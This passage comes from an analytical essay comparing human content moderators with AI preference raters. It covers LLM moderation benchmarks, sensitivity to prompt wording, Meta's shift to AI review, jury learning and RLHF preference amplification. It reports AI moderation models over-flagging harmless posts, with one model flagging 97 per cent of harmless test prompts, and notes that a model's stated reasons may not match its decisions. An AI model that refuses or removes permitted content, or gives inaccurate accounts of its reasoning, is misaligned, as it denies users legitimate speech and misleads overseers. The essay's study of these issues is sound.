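A small golden set is also a weak test. A model that disagrees with the experts on 6 per cent of posts still has nearly a 5 per cent chance of matching them on all 50 posts in a set (0.94^50 ≈ 0.045), so a perfect result on 50 examples can't rule out an error rate of that size. A perfect result is even weaker evidence if the experts have rewritten the policy around those same examples. They would then need to label new ones to find out how well the policy works.

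OpenAI compared GPT-4 with human moderators. According to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*, the model did about as well as lightly trained moderators. Well-trained moderators did better than the model in every area tested, though often not by much. VentureBeat (2023) described GPT-4 as better than the lightly trained moderators, but agreed that the well-trained ones outperformed it.

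Moderators therefore seem to gain something from thorough training that GPT-4 didn't get from the policy. It could be skill in reading posts or familiarity with what the policy's writers had in mind. If OpenAI scored everyone against its experts' labels, as the method suggests, people who had absorbed the experts' unwritten assumptions would have scored well partly for that reason.

Dave Willner, who wrote most of Facebook's first full rulebook, had until recently run trust and safety at OpenAI, and OpenAI thanked him in its post. He told Platformer that GPT-4 was probably not more accurate than he was but was "competitive for at least some categories" with the median person doing the work. Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation*, which reprints his remarks, is more skeptical. It points out that a language model can give different answers to the same input, which is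 a problem when users already complain of unequal treatment. It also warns that the model's explanation of a label may not be accurate.

The second objection is less damaging to the method than it looks. If an inaccurate explanation leads an expert to write a clearer sentence, and the model then labels new posts correctly, the expert has still improved the policy. The inaccuracy matters much more if the company sends the explanation to a user as the reason for removing a post.

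### A policy supplied at the time of use

A traditional classifier is trained on thousands of examples that people have labelled under the policy, not on the policy itself, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two free models that instead take the policy as input along with a post, and return a label with written reasoning. A gaming forum could therefore change its rule about discussing cheats without retraining the model.

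OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives their scores on three tests. In the first, OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted the model as right only if its label under every policy matched the golden set. The other two use F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that a system catches:

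F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Model | All policy labels correct | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal version | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

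A model can score 46 per cent overall and still be much more accurate on each policy. If there were five policies and the errors were unrelated, a model that was right 86 per cent of the time on each would get all five right on about 47 per cent of posts. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies or a score for human moderators on the same posts. The scores are a year old, and newer models may do better.

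The two large gpt-oss models received the same policies, but the one with extra training scored 14 points higher. OpenAI says it began developing Safety Reasoner by rewarding a model for matching experts' correct judgments, and that gpt-oss-safeguard implements the same approach. So the policy alone was not enough for the model without the extra training. That training may have taught a general skill of applying written policies, or it may have taught the experts' views of particular kinds of content, and the scores don't show which.

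OpenAI has also found that a traditional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, even though the classifier has never seen the policy. This suggests that the policy leaves out something moderators need, which the people who labelled the examples presumably supplied. But if the same people labelled the test, the classifier may also have gained points by repeating their mistakes, as a moderator in Phoenix could by predicting the auditor's mistakes.

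### The same policy in different words

A model that decides by what a policy means should reach the same decisions when someone rewords the policy without changing its meaning. Researchers have found that models often don't. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor changes in wording or presentation can alter decisions on the same posts.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) explains that overall accuracy scores can hide the effect of a policy's layout on a model's decisions. Suppose a model judges 900 of 1,000 posts correctly when the policy is laid out as a list, and also 900 when it is laid out as paragraphs. If only half of the mistakes are on the same posts, changing the layout changes the decision on 100 posts, even though the accuracy score stays the same.

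*Safety-Flag* (2026) measured the effect of rewording the instruction given to several small models. On XSTest, a set of prompts that includes many harmless ones that sound dangerous, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97 per cent of the harmless prompts under the original instruction and 49 per cent under the reworded one. The rates for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B barely changed, rising from 21 to 24 per cent and from 34 to 35 per cent respectively.

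The researchers also kept the wording and swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On a benchmark called Ethics, this cut Gemma's false alarms from 26 to 4 per cent and raised its misses from 6 to 46 per cent. The letters don't affect what the policy requires, so the policy can't explain the change. Larger models may be less sensitive to such changes, and a company could run each post through several versions of the prompt to check whether the decision holds. Moderators are sensitive to wording too, so a fair comparison would also give people two versions of a policy.

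*Case as Judge* avoids some of the problem by not using the written policy when it decides a post. Its system finds stored cases that resemble the new post and counts the label of each sufficiently similar case as a vote. To change the policy, the company relabels the cases. Decisions then depend heavily on who labelled the cases and which ones they chose to store, rather than on how somebody phrased a rule.

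Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use proudly about themselves, are a harder test because the same word can appear in both friendly and hateful posts. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports an audit of four general-purpose language models and four systems built for moderation, using posts that community members had annotated. Only systems with the policy in the prompt could be steered. Even then, adding explicit definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions.

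A model might remove a gay man's affectionate use of a slur, then remove it again after the company adds a definition of reclaimed speech, this time citing the definition. Someone who read only the model's stated reasons would think it had followed the new instruction. The people in Röttger's experiment who had only a short definition of hate speech also seem to have relied on their own views.

Many companies buy moderation from a service that doesn't let them supply a policy. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five such services, from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Google's sister company Jigsaw. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and posts that argued against hatred, and missed hatred that used no slur or obvious keyword,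 such as a machine-generated sentence that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

These mistakes resemble those of the moderator in India who deleted every word her software highlighted, but a classifier can learn to make them from its training examples. Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that human moderators' stereotypes can enter the labels and then the model. Their audit is therefore evidence about systems that learn from labels, and it provides much less evidence about how well a model can follow a policy a company gives it.

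### What Meta has handed over

Meta has moved beyond testing language models and begun to deploy them, according to its integrity report for the first half of 2026. In May 2025, it reported that the models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", according to the public radio station WYSU (2025). In March 2026, it announced that it would rely less on outside vendors for enforcement over the next few years (Meta, 2026). Accenture has supplied some of its moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

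The replacement seems to have happened sooner than "the next few years." heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing a Financial Times report, says language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review. Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the same report, says the first half was replaced in 2025.

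Meta says the models perform better than its review teams. In its early tests, they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. According to the Financial Times report, the models made 13 per cent fewer errors than people on average and found 10 per cent more violations. Zuckerberg estimated in 2018 that moderators made the wrong call in one case in ten. If that rate still held, 13 per cent fewer errors would leave the models wrong in 8.7 per cent of cases. That would be a modest improvement, and it would vary considerably between types of content.

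All these figures come from Meta, which chose what to test. Employees complained that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that Meta had too few ways of measuring the models' performance for such a fast rollout. Meta rejects the criticism and denies that its main motive is to save money, though the change is expected to save it billions of dollars a year.

People at Meta still write the policies and design, train and evaluate the models. They also make what Meta calls the most complex, high-impact decisions, including reports to the police and final appeals from users whose accounts it has disabled. Meta wants AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their methods. Contractors have done much of that work and are the first to lose it as Meta lets their employers' contracts lapse, though some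 will also no longer have to view graphic content all day.

Some of the reviewers' judgment remains, because Meta, like TikTok in London, trained its systems partly on reviewers' past decisions. Meta used their decisions in appeals. If a Moroccan contractor used to recognise an insult that her colleagues missed, a model trained on her decisions may recognise it after she has left, but it would need another source for insults invented later. Meta says that its systems adapt to new slang and code words, and that they cover languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. It hasn't published error rates by language that would let outsiders check these claims.

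### Where the discretion goes

Replacing moderators with a model removes some kinds of discretion, such as skipping the de-ranking menu to meet a target or making decisions with an auditor in mind to protect one's job. A model also won't refuse to apply a rule out of conscience unless its training leads it to. Facebook's mistaken slide about Indian law would probably have led to more wrongful flags if a model had applied it, because some moderators might have hesitated.

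Computing costs limit how much a model can review, much as time pressure limits human moderators. OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard can be too slow and expensive to run on everything a platform publishes, so the company uses smaller classifiers to choose what its internal version reviews. In some recent launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16 per cent of all its computing to this kind of review. A platform with less money would have to let more posts through without a careful reading, much as it would with too few moderators.

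The policy also still has gaps. In OpenAI's 2023 method, the experts who label the golden set decide what counts as a correct reading, and the policy writers then change the text to match. For a case that neither group foresaw, the result depends on the model's training and, in the models that *Safety-Flag* tested, sometimes on the order of the answers. Buyl and colleagues found that language models also differ in how they rank conflicting principles. Discretion therefore moves from thousands of contractors mostly to a few experts and whoever trained the model, though some results depend on arbitrary formatting.

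Using a single model also hides disagreement between reviewers. If 60% of experienced reviewers would remove a certain kind of sarcastic post, a model that always removes such posts is consistent, but the other 40% would think its decisions were wrong. Unless the company keeps asking several people about the same posts, it won't see the disagreements that might have shown that the rule was unclear.

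All this counts against the idea that the policy's text alone determines a decision. But under the instrument view, a moderator who knows that "shoga" can mean "friend" is still an instrument. A model that lacks this knowledge will do worse than she does, even if she never substitutes her own opinion for the policy's. A gap between the two is evidence of independent judgment only if it remains once the model can understand the posts as well as she can.

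Agreement between a model and moderators is also hard to interpret, because it may come from knowledge they share outside the policy. The model learned language from text that people wrote, and developers may have trained it further on experts' labels. If a policy says "no slurs" without listing them, the model and the moderators may remove the same words because both learned elsewhere which words are slurs. A company could partly check this by running the model once with the full policy and once with only its title. If the decisions hardly changed, the model would be making little use of the detailed text.

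### Choosing whose judgment decides

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) assumes that people who label posts sometimes disagree because they hold different views, which a clearer policy would not resolve. Developers usually combine such labels by majority vote, so the largest group in the dataset decides, even though no one chose that group to do so. In one test on toxic comments, accounting for the labels from outside the majority cut a classifier's score from 0.95 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

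One system learns to predict how each labeller would rate a new comment. The operator then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The system draws labellers who fit, predicts each one's rating and combines the ratings. It repeats this with other juries of the same make-up, and can work out the smallest change in membership that would reverse the result.

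Suppose 90 per cent of the labellers in a dataset belong to group A and 10 per cent to group B. If 40 per cent of A and 80 per cent of B think a comment is toxic, then 44 per cent of all the labellers do, and a majority vote leaves the comment up. On a jury with equal numbers from each group, the expected share is 60 per cent, and the comment comes down. The labellers' opinions are the same in both cases, but the operator has given B half the seats, perhaps because the comment is about B.

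Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset would have supplied, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Using these juries changed the system's decision on 14 per cent of comments.

So the choice of labellers changed about one decision in seven, even though the rule stayed the same. The study doesn't show that the new decisions were better, because it has no independent right answer to compare them with, and Gordon and colleagues argue that there often isn't one. But a company that uses a single expert's golden set has also chosen a jury, with one member, and jury learning at least requires the company to state its choice.

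This is closer to the constituent view than anything Meta or OpenAI describes, because labellers' opinions count as opinions. Yet the labellers don't choose the jury or consent to its use, and a moderator who dislikes a result could change the jury's makeup until she gets a different one. The jurors also never see the comment, so the system has to predict their ratings. Its predictions missed a juror's actual rating by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model, so a predicted vote sometimes differs from the one the juror would have cast.

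## Where the comparison between moderators and raters holds and where it fails

Researchers and journalists have documented some of the four things that workers can add to a written policy much better than others. In the table, evidence is strong if several workers or a company's own data support it, and weak if it depends on one person's account or on inference. "Absent" means only that nobody reported it.

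| Case | Main sources | Reading the case | Filling a gap | Departing from the rule | Changing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FanBase's in-house team | Roberts and colleagues | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Facebook's early rulebook | Leaked manuals, former managers | Weak | Weak | Absent | Absent |
| Facebook's Phoenix site | Newton | Weak | Strong | Absent | Absent |
| Moderators in India under quotas | Chatterjee and colleagues | Weak | Weak | Strong | Absent |
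| Arabic and Kiswahili moderators | Elswah, BSR | Strong | Weak | Absent | Absent |
| Large Chinese platforms | Zhao and Zhang, Wang | Weak | Strong | Absent | Strong |
| Raters with little guidance | Anthropic, Zhang and colleagues | Weak | Strong | Absent | Absent |
| Raters with detailed guidelines | Röttger and colleagues, press reports | Weak | Weak | Weak | Absent |

There is at least some evidence in every case that people had to interpret the rules and fill gaps in them. However specific the rulebook was, someone had to work out what a word meant in Tunis or decide what to do about a picture the rules didn't mention.

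There is much less evidence that workers override rules. The only strong evidence comes from India, where moderators skipped steps to meet a quota. Americans who worked with Indian teams also complained that those teams removed bikini pictures the rules permitted. That complaint is the closest thing to evidence that moderators overrule rules because they disagree with them.

Moderators changed the rules in two cases. FanBase consulted them, and the Chinese platforms used their corrections as data. Nobody has reported either practice with AI raters.

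Some of the contrast between cases comes from how researchers collected the evidence. Someone watching a moderator's screen can see her skip a step she might not mention in an interview, and a dataset of raters' choices usually doesn't include their reasons.

### Working conditions

The comparison is most convincing on working conditions, partly because some people do both jobs. *AURA* (2024) interviewed 22 people who did content-related work, of whom 16 had moderated content and 16 had labelled data, so at least ten had done both. The interviewees were volunteers and referrals, so the figures don't show how much the two workforces overlap in general. GIZ argues that management by algorithm makes both data work and moderation more precarious.

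AI developers use outside suppliers, as platforms do. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* relays a September 2026 investigation by the technology site 404 Media. Some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, and the firm Mercor supplies some of the people who review ChatGPT material. Some assignments pay more than $50 an hour. Moderators in Phoenix earned $15 an hour in 2019, so at least some raters are much better paid than those moderators were.

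Both groups have to keep their work secret. The contractors who spoke to 404 Media weren't allowed to talk to the press, and moderators in Phoenix had promised not even to acknowledge that Facebook was Cognizant's client. Raters may know less about their work than moderators do. In SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, a freelance writer who had rated AI answers for several outside companies recalled never knowing whose product the work helped shape.

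Coyne writes that developers can also check raters' work by measuring how often raters agree with one another or with "gold label" answers from the designers. Either measure would reward raters for predicting someone else's answer, as in Phoenix. Designers also have to decide whether to remove raters who give too many unexpected responses.

Some developers check for more than agreement. Meta's Community Alignment project mainly tested whether raters were paying attention, and auditors on OpenAI projects look for raters who have used AI to do the work. These auditors are instructed not to use detection software or tell raters why they are under suspicion. They treat unusually fast work as a warning sign, whereas managers in Phoenix questioned moderators who were too slow.

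Raters still complain about time pressure. One described "unrealistic time limits" in a Guardian article that SlashGear quotes, and the SlashGear writer had found the same. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the Communications Workers of America union, lists time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among their problems. These complaints are credible, but they don't show that raters are as rushed as the Indian moderators.

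Instructions change for both moderators and raters. *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai that also relays reporting by 404 Media, describes raters who score ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 7. One rater said the guidelines changed often and some requirements were hard to reconcile.

In December 2024, Google reportedly stopped letting some raters of its Gemini model skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or maths. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, new guidance told the raters, who worked through the contractor GlobalLogic, to rate the parts they understood and add a note. One contractor said he thought the point of skipping was "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

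The Kenyan moderators who had to decide on Tanzanian posts they didn't understand were in much the same position as raters who score answers on subjects they don't know. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, which they can do without expertise. That defence is reasonable if Google uses their scores only for style and format. Otherwise, a rater who doesn't know the subject may reward a wrong answer because it is confident and well formatted.

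### Enforcing a ban and ranking answers

A moderator decides whether a post violates the policy, a decision that *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) calls a verdict. A preference rater instead has to say which of two answers is better, even if both are acceptable or both are terrible.

This matters most when no rule applies. A moderator who finds no rule against a post has a reason to leave it up, but a rater who finds no guideline favouring either answer usually still has to pick one, and the developer can train on that choice. Moderators don't always leave posts up by default, though. Facebook once told its Indian team to remove anything else that felt sexual, even if its rules didn't list it, and the Chinese platforms hold back many posts that are probably harmless.

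A ban also leaves many easy cases. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators used written guidelines to label posts from the social network Bluesky. They agreed on every post in the safe set, but disagreed 120 times in the "near-moderated" set and 163 times in the moderated set. Most disagreements were about rudeness, intolerance or threats. The policy manager at Phoenix told Newton that most posts there were mild, and that people had reported them because they didn't want to see them.

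A rater often compares two answers that the same model gave to the same prompt. The answers may differ very little, so close decisions probably make up more of a rater's work than of a moderator's. Some of these decisions won't matter much, because the answers are almost equally good.

Another difference is that moderators have to work out what a stranger meant by a post. A model's answer has no such author, so raters have to understand the person who asked the question instead. Báo Gia Lai reports that ChatGPT raters read the user's request and identify its purpose before they judge the answers. A rater who mistakes a novelist's question about poison for a murderer's will probably prefer the wrong answer, much as a moderator may misread a sarcastic caption.

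Banning content and ranking answers differ less in practice than in theory. Raters on the *Safe RLHF* project checked answers against a list of harms, and ChatGPT's raters look for particular faults, such as excessive flattery or language that presents the model as having human feelings. A rater who marks an answer as unsafe does almost the same job as a moderator. Choosing between two harmless answers about a user's health is much less like moderation.

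### Who can object

When a moderator wrongly removes a post, its author is affected immediately and can usually appeal. A rater who wrongly prefers an overcautious medical answer harms no one until a model trained on such choices gives someone unhelpful advice. That user can complain about the advice or ask again, but has no way of knowing that a rater's choice contributed to it.

Buyl and colleagues make a similar point by comparing raters with judges. Legal precedents develop case by case, which gives other courts time to review and correct them. A rater makes many choices that each seem minor, but once the developer deploys the model, it can reproduce the results "across millions of interactions".

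Users have some influence, because some companies ask them to choose between two answers and train on the result, as *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. But a user who does this is acting as another rater and can't overturn an earlier choice.

Appeals protect users less well when a moderator fails to act. When the audio moderator in India skipped posts she should have de-ranked, the people impersonated by the accounts behind them had no decision to appeal. So the contrast with raters is clearer for wrongful removals than for harmful posts that stay up.

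### A 60 to 40 split

A larger difference is how widely each decision applies. Suppose the rules are silent about a kind of sarcastic post, and 60 per cent of moderators would remove it. The platform sends each post to one moderator, more or less at random, so out of 1,000 such posts, moderators will remove about 600 and leave up the rest.

Suppose 60 per cent of moderators would decide one way about a joke and 40 per cent the other, and one moderator, chosen at random, reviews each post. Two users who post the joke will get different results 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and they will reasonably complain that the platform is inconsistent. If the joke is posted 1,000 times, the minority's judgment will decide about 400 of the posts. The 60 per cent is invented, and real figures are scarce. According to *Venire* (2024), only two studies had tried to measure directly how often moderators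 disagree, both using comments from Reddit communities.

Now suppose that 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A, which tells a tired user to see a doctor, to answer B, which tells him to relax and sleep. The guidelines don't say which is better. The developer first fits a reward model to these choices. If A's score is g points higher than B's, the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula predicts that raters will choose A with probability σ(g). The best fit makes this prediction equal to the observed share:

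σ(g) = 0.6, so g = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405.

This step assumes that the developer uses every individual choice, has enough of them to estimate the split accurately, and lets the reward model give A and B whatever scores fit best.

The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the model's probabilities haven't changed and grows as they move further from the original values. The developer multiplies it by a number, β, so a smaller β allows more change.

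Suppose that these are the only two answers and that the starting model gives each half the time. Let q be the trained model's probability of giving A. Only the gap between the scores matters, so we can set B's score to zero. The best q is then the one that maximises

0.405q − β [ q ln(q / 0.5) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / 0.5) ].

The first term is the average reward and the rest is the penalty. At the best value, a small increase in q would add exactly as much penalty as reward, which happens when

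ln( q / (1 − q) ) = 0.405 / β.

If β is 0.1, the right-hand side is 4.05, so the odds of A are e^4.05, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A about 98 per cent of the time. If the starting model isn't evenly split, training multiplies its original odds by about 58.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for any number of answers, though its β is the inverse of the one used here. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) expresses the result as a power. If raters favour A by 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, a β of 0.1 raises that ratio to the tenth power, which is again about 58. Developers typically use a β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to the same paper.

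The next table applies the same formula to other splits, with an evenly split starting model each time.

| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With a β of 1, the model's answers would match the raters' split. Developers use smaller values, which can let even a small majority determine nearly every answer. The score gap reflects how divided the raters were, not how much better A is, but the model earns more reward by always giving A, and a weak penalty does little to prevent that.

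In the moderation example, the minority decided 400 cases out of 1,000, whereas here the model gives B in only about 17 answers out of 1,000. The guidelines still don't mention tired users, but the model now acts almost as if they contained a rule to send them to a doctor. 40 per cent of the raters would have chosen differently.

### How the result depends on the assumptions

The starting model can matter more than the raters. If it gave A only 10 per cent of the time, the same training would raise this to 87 per cent. If it gave A 1 per cent of the time, training would raise this to only 37 per cent, and the minority's answer would still be more common. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme version "preference collapse", in which an answer that the starting model almost never gives stays almost absent whatever the raters prefer. The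 paper reports that this happened in experiments with two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time, even if it scores only slightly higher than the next best.

Real training may also stop well short of the best value. Buyl and colleagues found no sign that training brought Llama 3 or Mistral closer to the raters' ranking of principles. The 98 per cent is a mathematical result that assumes training succeeds completely, and nobody has measured it in a deployed model.

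Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects discard the minority's choices before this stage by taking a majority vote on each pair and training only on the winner. If A wins every vote, a larger score gap always fits the data slightly better, so the gap can keep growing until the developer stops training or something else limits it.

Halpern and colleagues explain that, in an idealised setting, a reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, which is how often people prefer an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. This favours answers that few people strongly dislike, so when there are more than two answers, the top-ranked one may not be the majority's first choice.

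Suppose that 45 per cent of raters want a firm warning, 45 per cent want reassurance, and both groups rank a bland compromise second. The other 10 per cent put the compromise first and are evenly divided about the rest. The compromise beats each rival 55 to 45. If the model starts out giving all three answers equally often and β is 0.1, it would end up giving the compromise about 79 per cent of the time, although only one rater in ten liked it best. If moderators split the same way over whether to remove a post, leave it up or add a warning label, they would add the label only 10 per cent of the time.

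### Random choices and shared shortcuts

If raters choose at random between A and B, they split evenly, the score gap is zero and training doesn't change the balance between the two answers. Careless raters therefore don't teach the model a rule of their own, provided there are enough of them and their carelessness doesn't favour one answer.

Raters who choose at random or deliberately answer wrongly don't protect the minority view much either. One contractor who had trained models for several firms told 404 Media that they sometimes chose at random and sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose. If a fifth of raters choose at random and the rest still split 60 to 40 in favour of answer A, the overall split becomes 58 to 42, and the trained model gives A 96 per cent of the time instead of 98.

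Small samples are riskier because they can produce a majority by chance. If ten people judge a pair by tossing coins, they will split evenly only about a quarter of the time, and the reward model could learn a preference from a chance majority. In practice it learns from many similar pairs at once, so these majorities should largely cancel out, except on subjects with few comparisons.

Training can amplify shortcuts that many raters share. Raters hurried by the developer's time limit might tend to prefer whichever answer looks more thorough, much as moderators in India favoured actions with fewer steps. If this led raters to favour the longer answer 55 per cent of the time, the trained model could choose it 88 per cent of the time.

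Magnifying the majority's preference is sometimes useful. If A is factually correct and 40 per cent of raters chose B by mistake, a model that gives A 98 per cent of the time is better than one that reproduces their mistakes. Slocum and colleagues cite research attributing much of the 37 per cent disagreement in Anthropic's 2022 data to random noise. The calculation is the same whether the minority misread the answers or held a different view, so the developer can't tell whether the result is good without knowing why the minority disagreed.

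The loss of the minority's view is also partly a design choice. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model close to its starting point and one that rewards variety. At one setting, if the starting model favours neither answer, a 60 to 40 split among raters would produce a 60 to 40 split in answers. They found that quality began to fall as they moved towards that setting, perhaps because it also preserves the noise, and they got the best results at an intermediate setting.

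### Classifiers trained on moderators' decisions

Like raters' decisions, moderators' decisions have effects beyond the individual case, because platforms train classifiers on them. According to *CoPE* (2025), front-line reviewers are largely not "allowed" to use discretion. But moderators often have discretion without being granted it, and a classifier trained on their decisions can reproduce the results of that discretion.

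A classifier can remove a minority view from the results as completely as preference training can. If 60 per cent of moderators would remove each of 1,000 sarcastic posts, a well-calibrated classifier trained on their decisions will estimate a 60 per cent chance that each post breaks the rules. If the platform removes everything above 50 per cent, all 1,000 posts come down. If it requires 80 per cent confidence, all 1,000 stay up, which is the outcome the minority of moderators wanted.

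The objection therefore holds against any claim that only raters' choices affect more than the case being judged. Moderation at a large platform now resembles preference training much more than it did when a person decided every reported post.

Moderation classifiers and language models still differ in degree. The platform can change the classifier's threshold without retraining it, and can send every post with a score near 60 per cent to a person. A language model that gives answer A 98 per cent of the time shows no sign that raters were divided, although the developer could still find the small gap in the reward model's scores. Some platforms also let users appeal against removals by software.

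Preference training also usually has wider effects. A moderation classifier determines what happens to posts that people have already written. As Halpern and colleagues explain, developers expect a reward model to generalise from rated answers to unrated ones, from the prompts in the data to new prompts, and from the raters to a broader population. A preference that raters showed in questions about tiredness might influence answers about back pain or grief. The 60 to 40 calculation doesn't show how far it would spread, which is an empirical question.

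### Whether raters are more like constituents

The strongest argument that raters are more like constituents than moderators is that the developer is trying to learn from them which answers are better. An auditor can show that a moderator was wrong by pointing to a rule. But a reward model trained only on raters' choices has no other evidence of this, so the majority of raters sets the standard in cases the guidelines don't cover. When moderators decide cases their rules don't cover, each decision usually settles only one post.

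Some developers have also asked for raters' own views. Meta told people on the Community Alignment project not to consider what the company might value, while none of the platforms in the table gave moderators such an instruction. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, suggests that red teaming, in which workers write prompts to provoke bad answers, may also give workers more agency than moderation does.

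Developers seem to value raters' judgment even when there are guidelines. Mercor told 404 Media that it hires experts for their "expertise and judgement", and it removes people who use AI to complete tasks. If a developer only wanted its policy applied mechanically, it could often use a model for less than $50 an hour. This evidence isn't conclusive, because developers also have reason to worry that training on AI-generated text will make their models worse. A person can also have excellent judgment and still be an instrument, as a good translator is, with no right to decide what the text should say.

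The strongest opposing argument is that raters influence the model but have no authority over how their choices are used. A developer can reject a rater's choices, drop the rater or change β without telling anyone outside the company. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard methods treat annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a single truth. On that assumption, the 40 per cent who preferred B made a mistake, and the developer has no reason to ask them why.

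Raters are also a poor substitute for the public. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, about half of OpenAI's crowdworkers were Filipino or Bangladeshi, while Anthropic's were largely white. Neither group had a mandate from the models' future users. Moderators don't have a mandate from users either, but they know the result when they remove a post, and the FanBase team could at least argue with the head of policy about a rule.

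Raters may not know whether their choices have any effect. According to Engadget, Google said that Gemini raters' scores "do not directly impact our algorithms" and, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. Those measurements could still influence which model Google releases, but these raters have less direct influence than a moderator, whose decision can take a post down within seconds.

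The case against treating raters as constituents seems stronger when they work under a detailed policy. The developer wants them to apply its guidelines, and any influence they gain where the guidelines leave gaps is mostly a by-product of how it trains the model. The case is weaker for projects such as Community Alignment, where the developer asked for personal opinions.
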